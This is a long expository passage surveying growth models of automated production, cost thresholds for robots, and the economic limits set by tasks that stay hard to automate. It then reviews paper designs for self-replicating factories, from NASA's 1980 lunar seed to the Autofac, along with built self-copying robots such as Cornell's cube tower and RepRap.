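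The minimal route doesn't automate research, so it belongs in the first two rows. In the second row, growth speeds up only slowly. If growth starts at 60 per cent a year and depreciation is 8 per cent, ten years of steady progress raise growth to about 67 per cent. The minimal route can therefore produce a jump in the growth rate, but not a blow-up.

Land complicates the first row, because without technical progress a fixed amount of land must eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income. If machines can substitute for land as easily as the standard model assumes, a 5 per cent share slows growth very little. An economy that starts by growing at 60 per cent a year, again with depreciation of 8 per cent, would still be growing at 40 per cent after its capital had multiplied a thousandfold. If production instead needs land in nearly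 fixed proportions, output stops growing much sooner, however many machines there are.

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines complement workers in production and the population grows by 1 per cent a year. Automating research but not production raises long-run growth in this economy only from about a third of a per cent to half a per cent a year. They add that automated research might still matter a great deal, because it could lead to the robots that automate production.

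Software may be an exception. Trammell and Korinek report estimates of λ/β above 1 for software, which would let advances in research speed up further advances. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other fields. The economy reaches a singularity within six years. This route depends on machines producing better ideas, so it is closer to the intelligence explosion than to growth through construction robots.

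### How cheap the robots would have to be

Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives an early model of an economy in which machines gradually take over human jobs. At first the machines are expensive and do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest. The work left to people becomes more valuable, and wages rise. Later the machines do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

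Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3 per cent a year to about 40 per cent, roughly the rate at which he assumed computing would improve. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also predicts that consumption per mind, counting both people and machines, would fall because the number of minds would grow so fast. The 40 per cent figure is weak evidence for the minimal route, since it depends on computers continuing to get cheaper as well as on machines replacing workers.

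Trammell and Korinek use a similar model to find when robots become worth building. Owners can spend their capital on ordinary equipment, which helps workers, or on robots, which replace them. Robots pay once

K/L > P × α/(1 − α)

where P is the price of a robot that does one worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu use $70 trillion for American capital, 165 million for the workforce and 0.3 for α. That is about $424,000 of capital per worker, so owners would start replacing workers once a robot that could do the whole job cost less than about $1 million. As capital per worker grows, the threshold rises. Even a robot that never got any cheaper would therefore pay for itself eventually.

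Owners who switch to robots may stop buying the equipment that made workers productive. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can fall as a result, even while output grows fast, unless the technology that people work with improves quickly enough to compensate.

Explosive growth needs much cheaper robots. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technical progress at all, in which investment pays for both machine workers and the equipment they use. Growth passes 30 per cent a year if each machine worker costs no more than

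$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate from the price of computer chips that a digital worker could cost $15,000. At that price, explosive growth requires saving 20 per cent of output, about what Western countries have saved in the past. A construction robot also needs a body, for which *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows $30,000. That brings the total to $45,000 and the required saving rate to 43 per cent. At $100,000 the required rate is 75 per cent. Robots that cost between $150,000 and $1 million would be profitable and could put many people out of work without ever producing explosive growth.

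The formula also leaves out wear. If machines and robots wear out at 10 per cent a year, the $150,000 falls to about $100,000. But a robot that works day and night can replace several people, which lowers its cost per worker replaced. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and getting a working machine reduce growth only slightly.

Their review also considers nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and people's preference for goods and services that other people produce. They conclude that the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 are "about even". They warn against confidence in that figure, partly because it depends on growth models that nobody has tested under such conditions.

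### Whether the break has begun

If machines were already becoming good substitutes for workers, growth should be speeding up, the owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income, and information technology should be making up a rapidly growing share of capital. The economist William Nordhaus checked national statistics for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

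In Trammell and Korinek's summary of his results, growth is not rising, any increase in capital's share is modest and has other plausible causes, and the share of information technology is not rising sharply. Machines and workers still complement each other. Unpublished work by one of the two updates the tests to 2025 and reaches the same conclusions. It also finds little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines have started to drive their own growth.

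These results are good evidence that no such break had begun by 2025, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once a capable construction robot existed, because nobody has tried selling one.

Computers show why cheap, abundant machines need not transform an economy. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in 2000 to 3 per cent. Businesses use far more computing than they did, but it has become so cheap that they spend a smaller share of their income on it. Construction's share of income might also fall if robots made building nearly free.

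### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth more than the tasks machines do well. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. For example, even with unlimited steel, a bridge can't be built without an engineer.

In their model, output combines a large number of tasks:

Y = (sum of α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i, α_i is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one task rises by 1 per cent relative to another, buyers cut their relative use of it by σ per cent. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5, in line with most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour.

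Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Output then multiplies by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this is 1/(1 − c). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider mental work that could be done at a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of all income, or half of labour's two-thirds share. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 50 per cent. This gain is sensitive to σ, falling to 14 per cent at σ = 0.25 and rising to 238 per cent at σ = 0.75.

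Automation has nevertheless been very important in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of all tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, and that machines improve at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, productivity would not have grown since then.

The shares come from asking ChatGPT which tasks on a long list machines performed in each year. Jones and Tonetti call this method the weak link in their results and describe the paper as very preliminary. Halving the pace of automation in their calculation cuts the lost growth to at least 45 per cent of the total.

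In a model fitted to this history, automation continues and machines also take over research tasks. Growth speeds up, but output per person is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been at the old growth rate, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. Making research 25 per cent more productive raises the 2040 figure to 22 per cent. In one version, people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, and growth eventually falls to half a per cent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In another, machines take over every task and growth rises without limit. The two versions follow almost the same path for the first 75 years.

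Jones and Tonetti estimate the time to blow-up as 1/(ε × initial growth rate). Their ε is 0.4, higher than the 1/3 in the five-year example, but their economy starts out growing at 1.4 per cent a year, so blow-up takes 178 years. With the same ε and a starting rate of 60 per cent, it would take a little over four years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the starting rate, which depends on whether machines can already replace most workers at the start.

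### One task in twenty

Binder considers weak links too and is much less worried. If people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers who used to do the other nineteen can move to it. Twenty times as many people then do that task, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. Binder expects that people will probably have worked out how to automate the rest by then.

The figure of twenty assumes that production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, the most pessimistic case (σ = 0). The table gives the largest possible increase in output if machines become infinitely productive at nineteen of twenty equally important tasks that people used to do.

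| Elasticity σ | If the freed workers do nothing | If they move to the remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

The first column follows from Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite automation, which holds the allocation of workers fixed. Reallocating them multiplies every result by a further factor of 20. The full model behind the 2040 and 2060 forecasts does reallocate workers, so this omission can't explain why those forecasts are so low.

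The pace of automation explains more. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks done by people fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, or by about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, the share would take another 77 years to reach 5 per cent. Automation accelerates in their model, so the share would reach that level somewhat sooner, but Binder's argument starts with it already there. He assumes that AI able to do human mental work already exists and can operate robots.

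Spread over 75 years, the same twentyfold increase adds about 4 per cent a year, which would be excellent but hardly a singularity. At one doubling a year, it takes a little over four years. Jones and Tonetti are also interested in the long run, when growth must slow to the pace of the tasks that people still do. Binder cares about how large the economy gets before that slowdown. A twentyfold increase would be more than enough to change the balance of military power, even if growth stopped afterwards.

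Jones and Tonetti measure all output, including health care and teaching, while Binder measures only physical production. He says that whether machines can replace doctors or lawyers doesn't affect how fast factories can build more factories. His measure is more useful for construction robots, though it leaves out much of what people want.

But the minimal route would leave people with more than one task in twenty, because they would still do the design, management and legal work. Suppose that physical work earns half of all wages, so that physical labour, other labour and capital each take a third of income. Robots then supply unlimited physical labour and capital, and the workers they free double the amount of other work. Output can grow sixfold if σ is 0.5, but can only double with fixed proportions. A sixfold increase over ten years would mean growth of about 20 per cent a year, which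 is very fast but below the 30 per cent benchmark. Growth would end there unless machines also took over mental work.

Even these figures hold only if displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. Bricklayers can't become structural engineers in a year, and some never will. If the scarce task needs a rare skill, the number of people with that skill limits growth, however many others are looking for work.

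### How the last tasks might go

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include calming a confused patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building. Rewiring is construction work, so the minimal route assumes robots will be able to do it.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how machines could learn such tasks. Every task that people or machines carry out produces data, which never wears out and makes machines better at that task and sometimes at similar ones. A robot could learn to rewire old buildings, for example, from recordings of electricians at work. Machines take over a task when they become cheaper than people at it.

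With a fixed amount of capital, automation may start quickly but always slows down. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for instance, going from 10 per cent to 5 would take as long as reaching 10 per cent did. Binder's hope of automating the final tasks within a few doublings therefore looks optimistic.

The result changes when the economy can build more capital. Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth then blows up in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Long-run wages stagnate. The model omits limits on land, ore and energy, so its blow-up, like the one in the five-year example, is not a forecast.

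In the model, people can keep many jobs without holding growth back. They do the last tasks because they are still cheaper than machines, and machines could take over if human labour became scarce and expensive enough. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where growth slows to half a per cent, machines can't do the last 3 per cent of tasks at any price. So for construction robots, it matters a great deal whether rewiring an old house is merely expensive for a machine or impossible.

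## Paper designs for self-replicating factories

Growth theory takes as given how many machines one machine can build in a year. Engineers designing a self-replicating factory have to calculate that number from masses, power supplies and production rates, and decide which parts to buy from outside. Several people have drawn up such designs since 1980, but nobody has built any of them.

### A 100-tonne seed on the Moon

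In the summer of 1980, NASA brought engineers and scientists together for about ten weeks to look for ways of automating space missions. One team studied self-replication and proposed landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon, where it would make more of itself from lunar soil (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*).

After landing, robots would put up a temporary solar array, set out radio beacons and level the ground. Five paving robots would then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, while other robots unpacked the machinery. After a year, the factory would be a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells.

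Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate the minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. Furnaces would cast parts from iron, aluminium, magnesium and basalt, and lasers would finish the parts that had to fit closely. Assembly robots would turn the parts into machines, and mobile robots would install these at the edge of the disc. Meanwhile, the mining robots would fill the inner side of the pit with waste so the factory could spread over it.

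| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | none listed |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380 kW–11 MW |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63–146 | 0.47–11.5 MW |

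The team used 100 tonnes and 1.7 megawatts as working values. Chemical processing accounts for about 61 of the 82 tonnes of spread in the mass totals and nearly all of the spread in power. The lower mass total omits the 3 tonnes the team listed for electronics fabrication.

The team picked 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much. Some of the equipment would also work poorly if it were much smaller. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed contains two plants of 1.25 tonnes each.

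The team also chose the copying time, one working year, and then estimated how much machinery a factory would need to make 100 tonnes in that time. In their growth table, a working year takes two calendar years, probably because solar cells produce no power during the two-week lunar night.

The team predicted that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years. To reach that, all the factories must work together on each new one, so that it can start helping sooner. Their number then multiplies by about 2.7 a year and reaches 12,367 after ten working years. If each factory builds only its own copy, the number doubles each year and reaches 512, which make 51,200 tonnes a year. Ten working years take 20 calendar years.

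### Matter, energy and information

The NASA team divided closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can process materials in every way needed to build a copy, energy closure if it can generate enough energy in the right form to power the work, and information closure if it can control the whole process itself.

The seed gets its energy from its solar roof and has to make more solar cells as it grows. The team estimated that a full description of the factory and its site would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Writing software that can run a mine, a chemical plant and a machine shop unattended is still hard. The team accepted that people on Earth might do some of the controlling, in which case information closure would be partial.

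Matter closure takes the most work to check. The team proposed a list of questions. Can the factory assemble all its machines? Can it make all their parts, extract all the materials for the parts and mine all the minerals? Can it transport, inspect, store and repair everything? Whenever an answer is no, the designer adds a machine and asks the same questions about it. Once the factory can make everything, the designer goes through the list twice more, first to check that it can make enough and then to check that it can do so fast enough.

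This process ends only if each round adds fewer new kinds of part than the last. Suppose the design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r further kinds that are not yet on the list. If r stays the same in every round, the final number is

N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r)

A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the parts list grows without limit. In practice r should fall as the list grows, because new machines can reuse screws and bearings already on it.

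The team argued that the list must end, because the world's industry makes all its own machines. Two engineers whose work the team drew on, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, added that all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part, and that a smaller number of machines can make those parts. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machines would be few enough to land on the Moon. The team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

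For raw materials, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory has to process to make a kilogram of itself. For each element, this extraction ratio is

R = O/(E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. The plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory needs.

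Suppose a hypothetical machine is half iron, 1 per cent copper and the rest basalt. Lunar soil contains 13.2 per cent iron, so R for iron is 0.5/(0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so its R is 747 kilograms. With aluminium wiring instead of copper, the factory needs only the 4 kilograms required for the iron. The NASA plan uses aluminium wire with insulation spun from basalt.

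The team compared three possible mixtures of elements. A factory with the same mixture as American industry, 84 elements, would process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass. A simpler mixture of 28 elements, based on the average person's use of materials, would require 1,631 kilograms, and the team's own 18-element design would require 45 kilograms. A 100-tonne copy of that design would take 4,500 tonnes of soil, compared with nearly 300,000 tonnes for the American mixture. In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its mass from between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Most of the soil would be needed to supply the rest.

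The team concluded that it might be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest from Earth, likely including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These calculations cover only chemical elements, so a kilogram of silicon counts towards closure once the plant has purified it, even if the factory cannot turn it into a computer chip.

### Four tonnes of imports per copy

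The highest closure in the earlier studies that the NASA team cited was 96 per cent. Those studies were about factories that made other products in space, not copies of themselves. If a 100-tonne factory achieved the same figure, each copy would need 4 tonnes from Earth. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, which means 1,023 copies and

4 × 1,023 = 4,092 tonnes

of imports. Half of this is for the last doubling.

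If the factories can double every year but rockets can deliver only 40 tonnes of imports a year, the first four doublings are unaffected, because they need 4, 8, 16 and 32 tonnes. The fifth needs 64 tonnes, so from then on imports limit growth to ten new factories, or 1,000 tonnes, a year. After ten years there are 76 factories, instead of the 1,024 there would be without the limit.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy (tonnes) | Imports for ten doublings (tonnes) | Year in which a 40-tonne limit first binds | Yearly growth after that (tonnes) |
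|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 20,460 | 3 | 200 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 | 4 | 400 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,092 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 | 7 | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 102 | 10 | 40,000 |

Each tenfold cut in imports allows only about 3.3 more doublings before growth reaches the limit. Wear eventually stops growth after that. If a factory lasts 20 years and the limit allows ten new ones a year, the number can't rise above 200, because at that point all ten new factories each year replace worn-out ones.

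The table starts at 80 per cent because Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, attributes that figure to the NASA seed. This is well below the 90 to 95 per cent the team recommended and would mean importing 20 tonnes for every copy.

A factory on Earth could pay for its imports by selling some of what it makes. Its growth would be limited by how fast suppliers such as chip plants can expand, rather than by a launch schedule.

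### Deserts, sheds and spaceships

Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt started considering self-replicating machines while looking for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they worked out that buying enough machinery to store the gas as a solid would bankrupt anyone who tried, so they concluded that the machines would have to build more machines.

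A 1995 design described in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* is a colony of specialised robots in a desert. Some robots scrape up dirt, others carry it to electric furnaces, and others shape the metals and silicon into parts and assemble them. The robots are 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on an electrified ceramic track, with about one robot for every 10 square metres. Their number would double every three to six months.

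Lackner and Wendt relied on the ten most common elements in desert soil to minimize digging, and used only those elements in the process chemicals. Freitas and Merkle point out that they didn't say what the robots themselves would be made of, so the design does not demonstrate full materials closure. The furnaces run at up to 2,300 °C, and hot hydrogen could leak from them and explode.

Lackner and Wendt considered a colony of a million square kilometres, about 4 per cent of North America. A colony that started at one hectare would reach that size after about 27 doublings, which would take between 7 and 13 years. At one robot per 10 square metres, it would contain 100 billion robots. Freitas and Merkle put the mass of each machine at about 20 kilograms, so importing even 1 per cent of the robots' total mass would require 20 million tonnes of parts.

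*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a different plan for the Moon, first published in 2013. The first set of machines weighs only 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It uses poor alloys to make a second generation 2.5 times as heavy as well-made machines would be. Later generations get better and make 90, then 95, then 99 per cent of their own electronics, until the sixth makes everything.

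In their model, if the machines work at half their maximum rate, Earth sends 12 tonnes in all and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment. At the full rate, Earth sends 41 tonnes and the Moon ends up with 40,000. Doubling the rate therefore gives about 256 times as much equipment. If the solar cells work 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size.

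In the model, if lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass that Earth has to send grows exponentially, and within a few decades even tiny chips become too expensive to launch. So the plan is to build clean laboratories on the Moon and make crude chips there. A single laboratory could supply the other sites, as specialised factories do on Earth, so Metzger and colleagues don't expect every site to have its own chip plant.

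*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a factory run by people, because Shubov thinks that a fully automatic one is beyond present technology and may remain so for a very long time. The factory would make simple parts and machines from local materials and get the most complicated ones from Earth. People on Earth would remotely operate a factory on the Moon, and astronauts would run one farther away.

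Each time the guided factory doubles, the number of astronauts rises by "a factor a little less than 2". If that factor is 1.8, then after 12 doublings there are about 4,100 times as many machines and nearly 1,200 times as many astronauts, so each astronaut looks after only 3.5 times as much machinery as at the start. This growth might be fast enough to settle the solar system, but construction would still need workers.

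The smallest of the designs is the Autofac, the metre-wide metal shed full of robot arms and machine tools. It weighs about 50 kilograms, and its designer expects it to copy itself in five weeks. He started from an estimate that a machinist would take a year to build all the machines in a machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size should work five times as fast, and a robot that never rests gets four times as much done. He then doubled the time because the robot is clumsier than a person, which gives

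1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year

The first Autofacs would rely entirely on purchased supplies, including 60 kilograms of steel castings and other parts per copy. Later ones would build windmills and a steel mill. The designer guesses that the smallest sensible mill could supply about 15,000 Autofacs, so the system would need thousands of them before making its own steel was worthwhile. Once the mill was running, each copy would need only a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other non-steel parts. But lubricant and cutting fluid make up 6 per cent of what an Autofac consumes, or more than 3 kilograms per copy. That is too much for the pack, so the system would need another source of oil.

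The plan is to have a billion Autofacs after three years. Half of them would be built in the last five weeks, which would require delivering 14 million starter packs a day.

| Design | Seed mass | Closure | Doubling time | Imports | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 90–95% by mass at first | 1 working year (2 calendar years) | Chips, bearings, precision instruments | Optional control from Earth |
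| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines | About 20 kg per machine | Ten common elements, full closure not demonstrated | 3–6 months | None listed in the survey | Little |
| Lunar industry of Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, then 12 or 41 in all | 90% of electronics in the third generation, 100% in the sixth | At most two new sets a year from each set | Electronics and robots, falling to zero | Remote operation, then loose supervision |
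| Shubov's guided factory | No figure | "Almost all parts" | No figure, but ideally under a year | The most complicated machines | Staff almost double with each doubling |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 92% by mass with its own steel | 5 weeks | Electronics, lubricant, wire, abrasives | Answers questions, less often per machine as numbers grow |

The masses in the table are not comparable because the NASA seed includes a mine and a chemical plant, whereas the Autofac starts as a machine shop that uses purchased steel. If the Autofac had to include a steel mill, its seed would also weigh many tonnes.

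### The dispute over the last few per cent

Writing about molecular robots in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, Szabo (1994) warned that closing the last 1 per cent might open more gaps than it filled. He compared the problem to metabolism. Even a bacterium, with its thousands of chemical reactions, depends on other organisms for food. The simplest self-sufficient organism may be the lichen, which grows very slowly.

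Szabo worries that r may be low for the brackets and gears on the parts list but above 1 for the parts that designers leave until last. Making a bracket takes a press and some steel, but making a chip takes very pure silicon, a clean room, special gases, lenses and measuring instruments, hardly any of which are useful for making brackets. The NASA team had already warned that machines added to fill a gap could create new gaps.

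Szabo said nobody had a good theory of how complex a closed system has to be. He didn't claim that full closure was impossible, and he thought computers might find designs that no engineer could.

Designers have mostly chosen to import the parts that are hard to make. This works well for the first few copies, but calculations of the imports needed show why it can't work permanently on the Moon. On Earth, it works only as long as the suppliers grow as fast as the factory.

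Metzger and colleagues would also accept worse parts, such as early lunar chips with fewer transistors than chips from Earth. The Autofac's designer would cut steel with hardened steel tools instead of carbide. Such compromises slow production, because a machine that weighs 2.5 times as much takes about 2.5 times as long to make with the same equipment. Poorer tools can also introduce errors that build up from copy to copy. The Autofac's designer answers that machinists learned between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that each generation of Autofacs could use the same methods.

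Another reply is to use fewer kinds of part. The Autofac's designer thinks four sizes of machine screw would be enough, although industry uses a vast number of kinds of fastener. In the NASA figures, using 18 elements instead of 84 cut the digging by a factor of 66, which supports this approach for raw materials but doesn't show that it works for parts. A motor still needs magnetic steel, insulated wire and bearings, and a critic of the Autofac pointed out that the steel for motor cores has to be in thin plates with insulation between them.

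These replies are convincing for metal structures, simple machines and perhaps solar cells, but much weaker for electronics. The NASA team and the Autofac's designer both take it for granted that chips would be imported, and Metzger and colleagues leave them until the fifth generation. None of the designs explains in detail how a small factory would make the machines that make chips.

### How fast and how reliably the machines would work

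Szabo thought that generality and speed probably trade off. Shubov collected figures that make this easy to check. A 25-tonne machine for making narrow steel pipe produces its own weight in two days, while machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. He estimates that metal would have to pass through about five machines to become a finished product, which brings the total to 12 to 20 days.

3D printers are far more flexible but much slower. Metzger and colleagues consider a 300-kilogram printer that makes a tenth of a kilogram an hour, which was typical of commercial printers when they wrote, and has power 70 per cent of the time. It needs

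300/(0.1 × 0.7) = 4,286 hours

to print its own weight, or about six months. They write three months, which is half of what their figures give. Adding more printers can't reduce this time, since each new printer also has to be copied. At this speed each lunar generation might have to work for ten years, so their main model assumes printers about four or five times as fast. They suggest printing moulds and then casting most of the parts.

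Specialised machines face the same trade-off, because a pipe mill can't make another pipe mill. A factory that uses them needs many different kinds, so its seed must be larger. It could copy itself in weeks only if all the machines were kept busy and the slowest part arrived on time.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle say that several paper designs lie close to a line on which copying time rises with the fourth root of mass. The fit is loose. By this rule, one of the designs, a 443-tonne space probe, should take about 1.5 times as long to copy as the 100-tonne lunar factory, but the planned times are 53.7 years for the probe and one year for the factory. The designers also chose these times or calculated them from assumptions, so agreement between them would be weak evidence about real machines.

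Layout can slow copying as well. On flat ground, a factory soon has neighbours on every side. Suppose every factory stands on a hexagonal plot and can build only on the plots next to it. After n rounds of copying there can be at most

1 + 3n(n + 1)

factories. This allows 217 after eight rounds, when yearly doubling would have produced 256, and only 1,261 after 20 rounds, when doubling would have produced more than a million. Freitas and Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that growth then happens only at the edge of the colony. The NASA team's answer was to leave corridors for transport and to send some copies to distant sites. That would restore exponential growth, but it adds vehicles and roads to the list of things the factory must copy.

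Breakdowns are harder to plan for. In a companion article on the lunar factory, Freitas wrote that a credible design should deal with reliability and repair. The NASA seed includes 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair, but nobody could know how often its machines would fail. If a factory has 1,000 machines and each runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it needs help, about one machine needs help every hour. After ten doublings, a machine somewhere in the colony needs help about every 3.5 seconds. Repair robots can keep up only if they fix nearly all the faults themselves, including their own.

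Metzger became more cautious about the lunar model. The 2013 version treated people on the Moon as desirable but not essential. In the later paper, he warned that the model might prove "far too simplistic" if hardware failed and nobody was there to repair it, and he assumed that the machines would work beside a lunar outpost. He estimated, by comparison with the International Space Station, that the industrial hardware would cost no more than $17 billion to $60 billion. He cites an estimate of $88 billion for the outpost, so having people nearby to fix the machines could cost more than the machines themselves.

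The NASA team knew that it couldn't settle such questions on paper, so it proposed a series of tests on Earth. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made sections, load its own software into the copy and switch it on. The copy would then have to build another one, which the team called the "fertility test". They expected this to take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million in 1980 dollars. Next, the robots would make other useful products. After that, they would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so they would have to make all the parts, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In the final test, which the team expected to be the hardest, they would start from ore and soil.

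## Machines that copy themselves, and robot factories in operation

Most self-copying robots built since 1980 attempt only the first of the NASA team's tests, in which a robot assembles its copy from ready-made sections. The RepRap 3D printer instead makes many of its own parts, and people assemble the copy. Commercial factories do some part-making and some assembly on a much larger scale, with staff to keep them running.

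### Cubes that stack up a copy

Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams built a robot with the engineer Hod Lipson at Cornell University and described it in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). The robot is a tower of four identical cubes, each about the size of a fist. Weiss wrote in Science News that each cube has two plastic halves that swivel along a diagonal plane, and contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. When the cubes swivel together, the tower bends over, so it can pick up a loose cube and set it down elsewhere.

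The tower takes new cubes from two feeding points and stacks them beside itself. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, the unfinished copy helps build itself, and the whole process takes two and a half minutes. Nobody steers the robot. People only refill the feeding points, according to the original caption, reprinted by pmokeefe (2005) in *Robotics*. Cornell's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), adds that the cubes draw power from contacts on the table.

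If the number of towers doubled every two and a half minutes, one tower would become a billion in an hour and a quarter. Someone would first have to manufacture about four billion cubes, each with its own motor and microprocessor. The robot makes none of its parts, so its closure by mass is zero.

In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) tried simpler components, with a robot that assembled six subsystems, though these still came from outside. Several groups had assembled a robot from basic elements by 2011, but *Evolution of Things* (2011) calls reproducing the elements themselves unsolved "even in principle". That is too strong, since the world's industry reproduces all its own elements, but no robot had done so.

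### A printer that prints printer parts

The RepRap began at the University of Bath as a printer whose owner could make another one for a friend. It prints its plastic parts, and people supply the rest and assemble it. According to the project's website, RepRap, the machine can make 70 per cent of itself. This is probably a share of the number of parts. The share by value would be lower, because the parts it can't make include the motors and electronics. The project planned for later versions to make their own circuitry, but not their chips.

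In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated that people had built about 4,500 RepRap printers in two and a half years. If they all descended from one printer, their number doubled about every two and a half months, faster than most proposed self-replicating factories would.

The growth owed a lot to hobbyists' enthusiasm and to shops that sold motors. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reported that by then hardly any owners printed other printers. The machines could copy most of their own parts, but a mass-produced printer cost much less.

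In *Towards cyclic fabrication systems*, Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) attempted some of what RepRap leaves out. A cyclic fabrication system is a network of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. They made some basic manufacturing tools, an electric motor built largely from raw materials, and a robot arm designed to assemble modules of the kind it was made from. These were separate experiments, so they show that some steps are possible but not that one system can do them all in sequence.

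### Robots made of standard blocks

Recent work has mostly returned to assembly. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues at MIT, 2022) presents a design for inchworm-like robots that walk over a lattice of blocks and add more blocks to it. The robots are made of similar blocks, some containing motors or a battery, so in principle they can build more robots as well as more lattice.

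Abdel-Rahman and colleagues calculated how much self-replication would speed up construction. A cube twice as wide contains eight times as many blocks, and each block has to travel about twice as far, so a single robot takes 16 times as long to build it. If the robot first builds helpers, and their number grows with the width of the cube, the time rises only eightfold. If some of the helpers are also larger and carry whole groups of blocks, it rises fourfold. This is a good argument for self-replication on large building projects, but it depends on a supply of finished blocks that never runs short.

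The magnets joining the modules were too weak for the robots to reproduce, as some of the same researchers acknowledged two years later. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the MIT laboratory, told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous version was "still years away".

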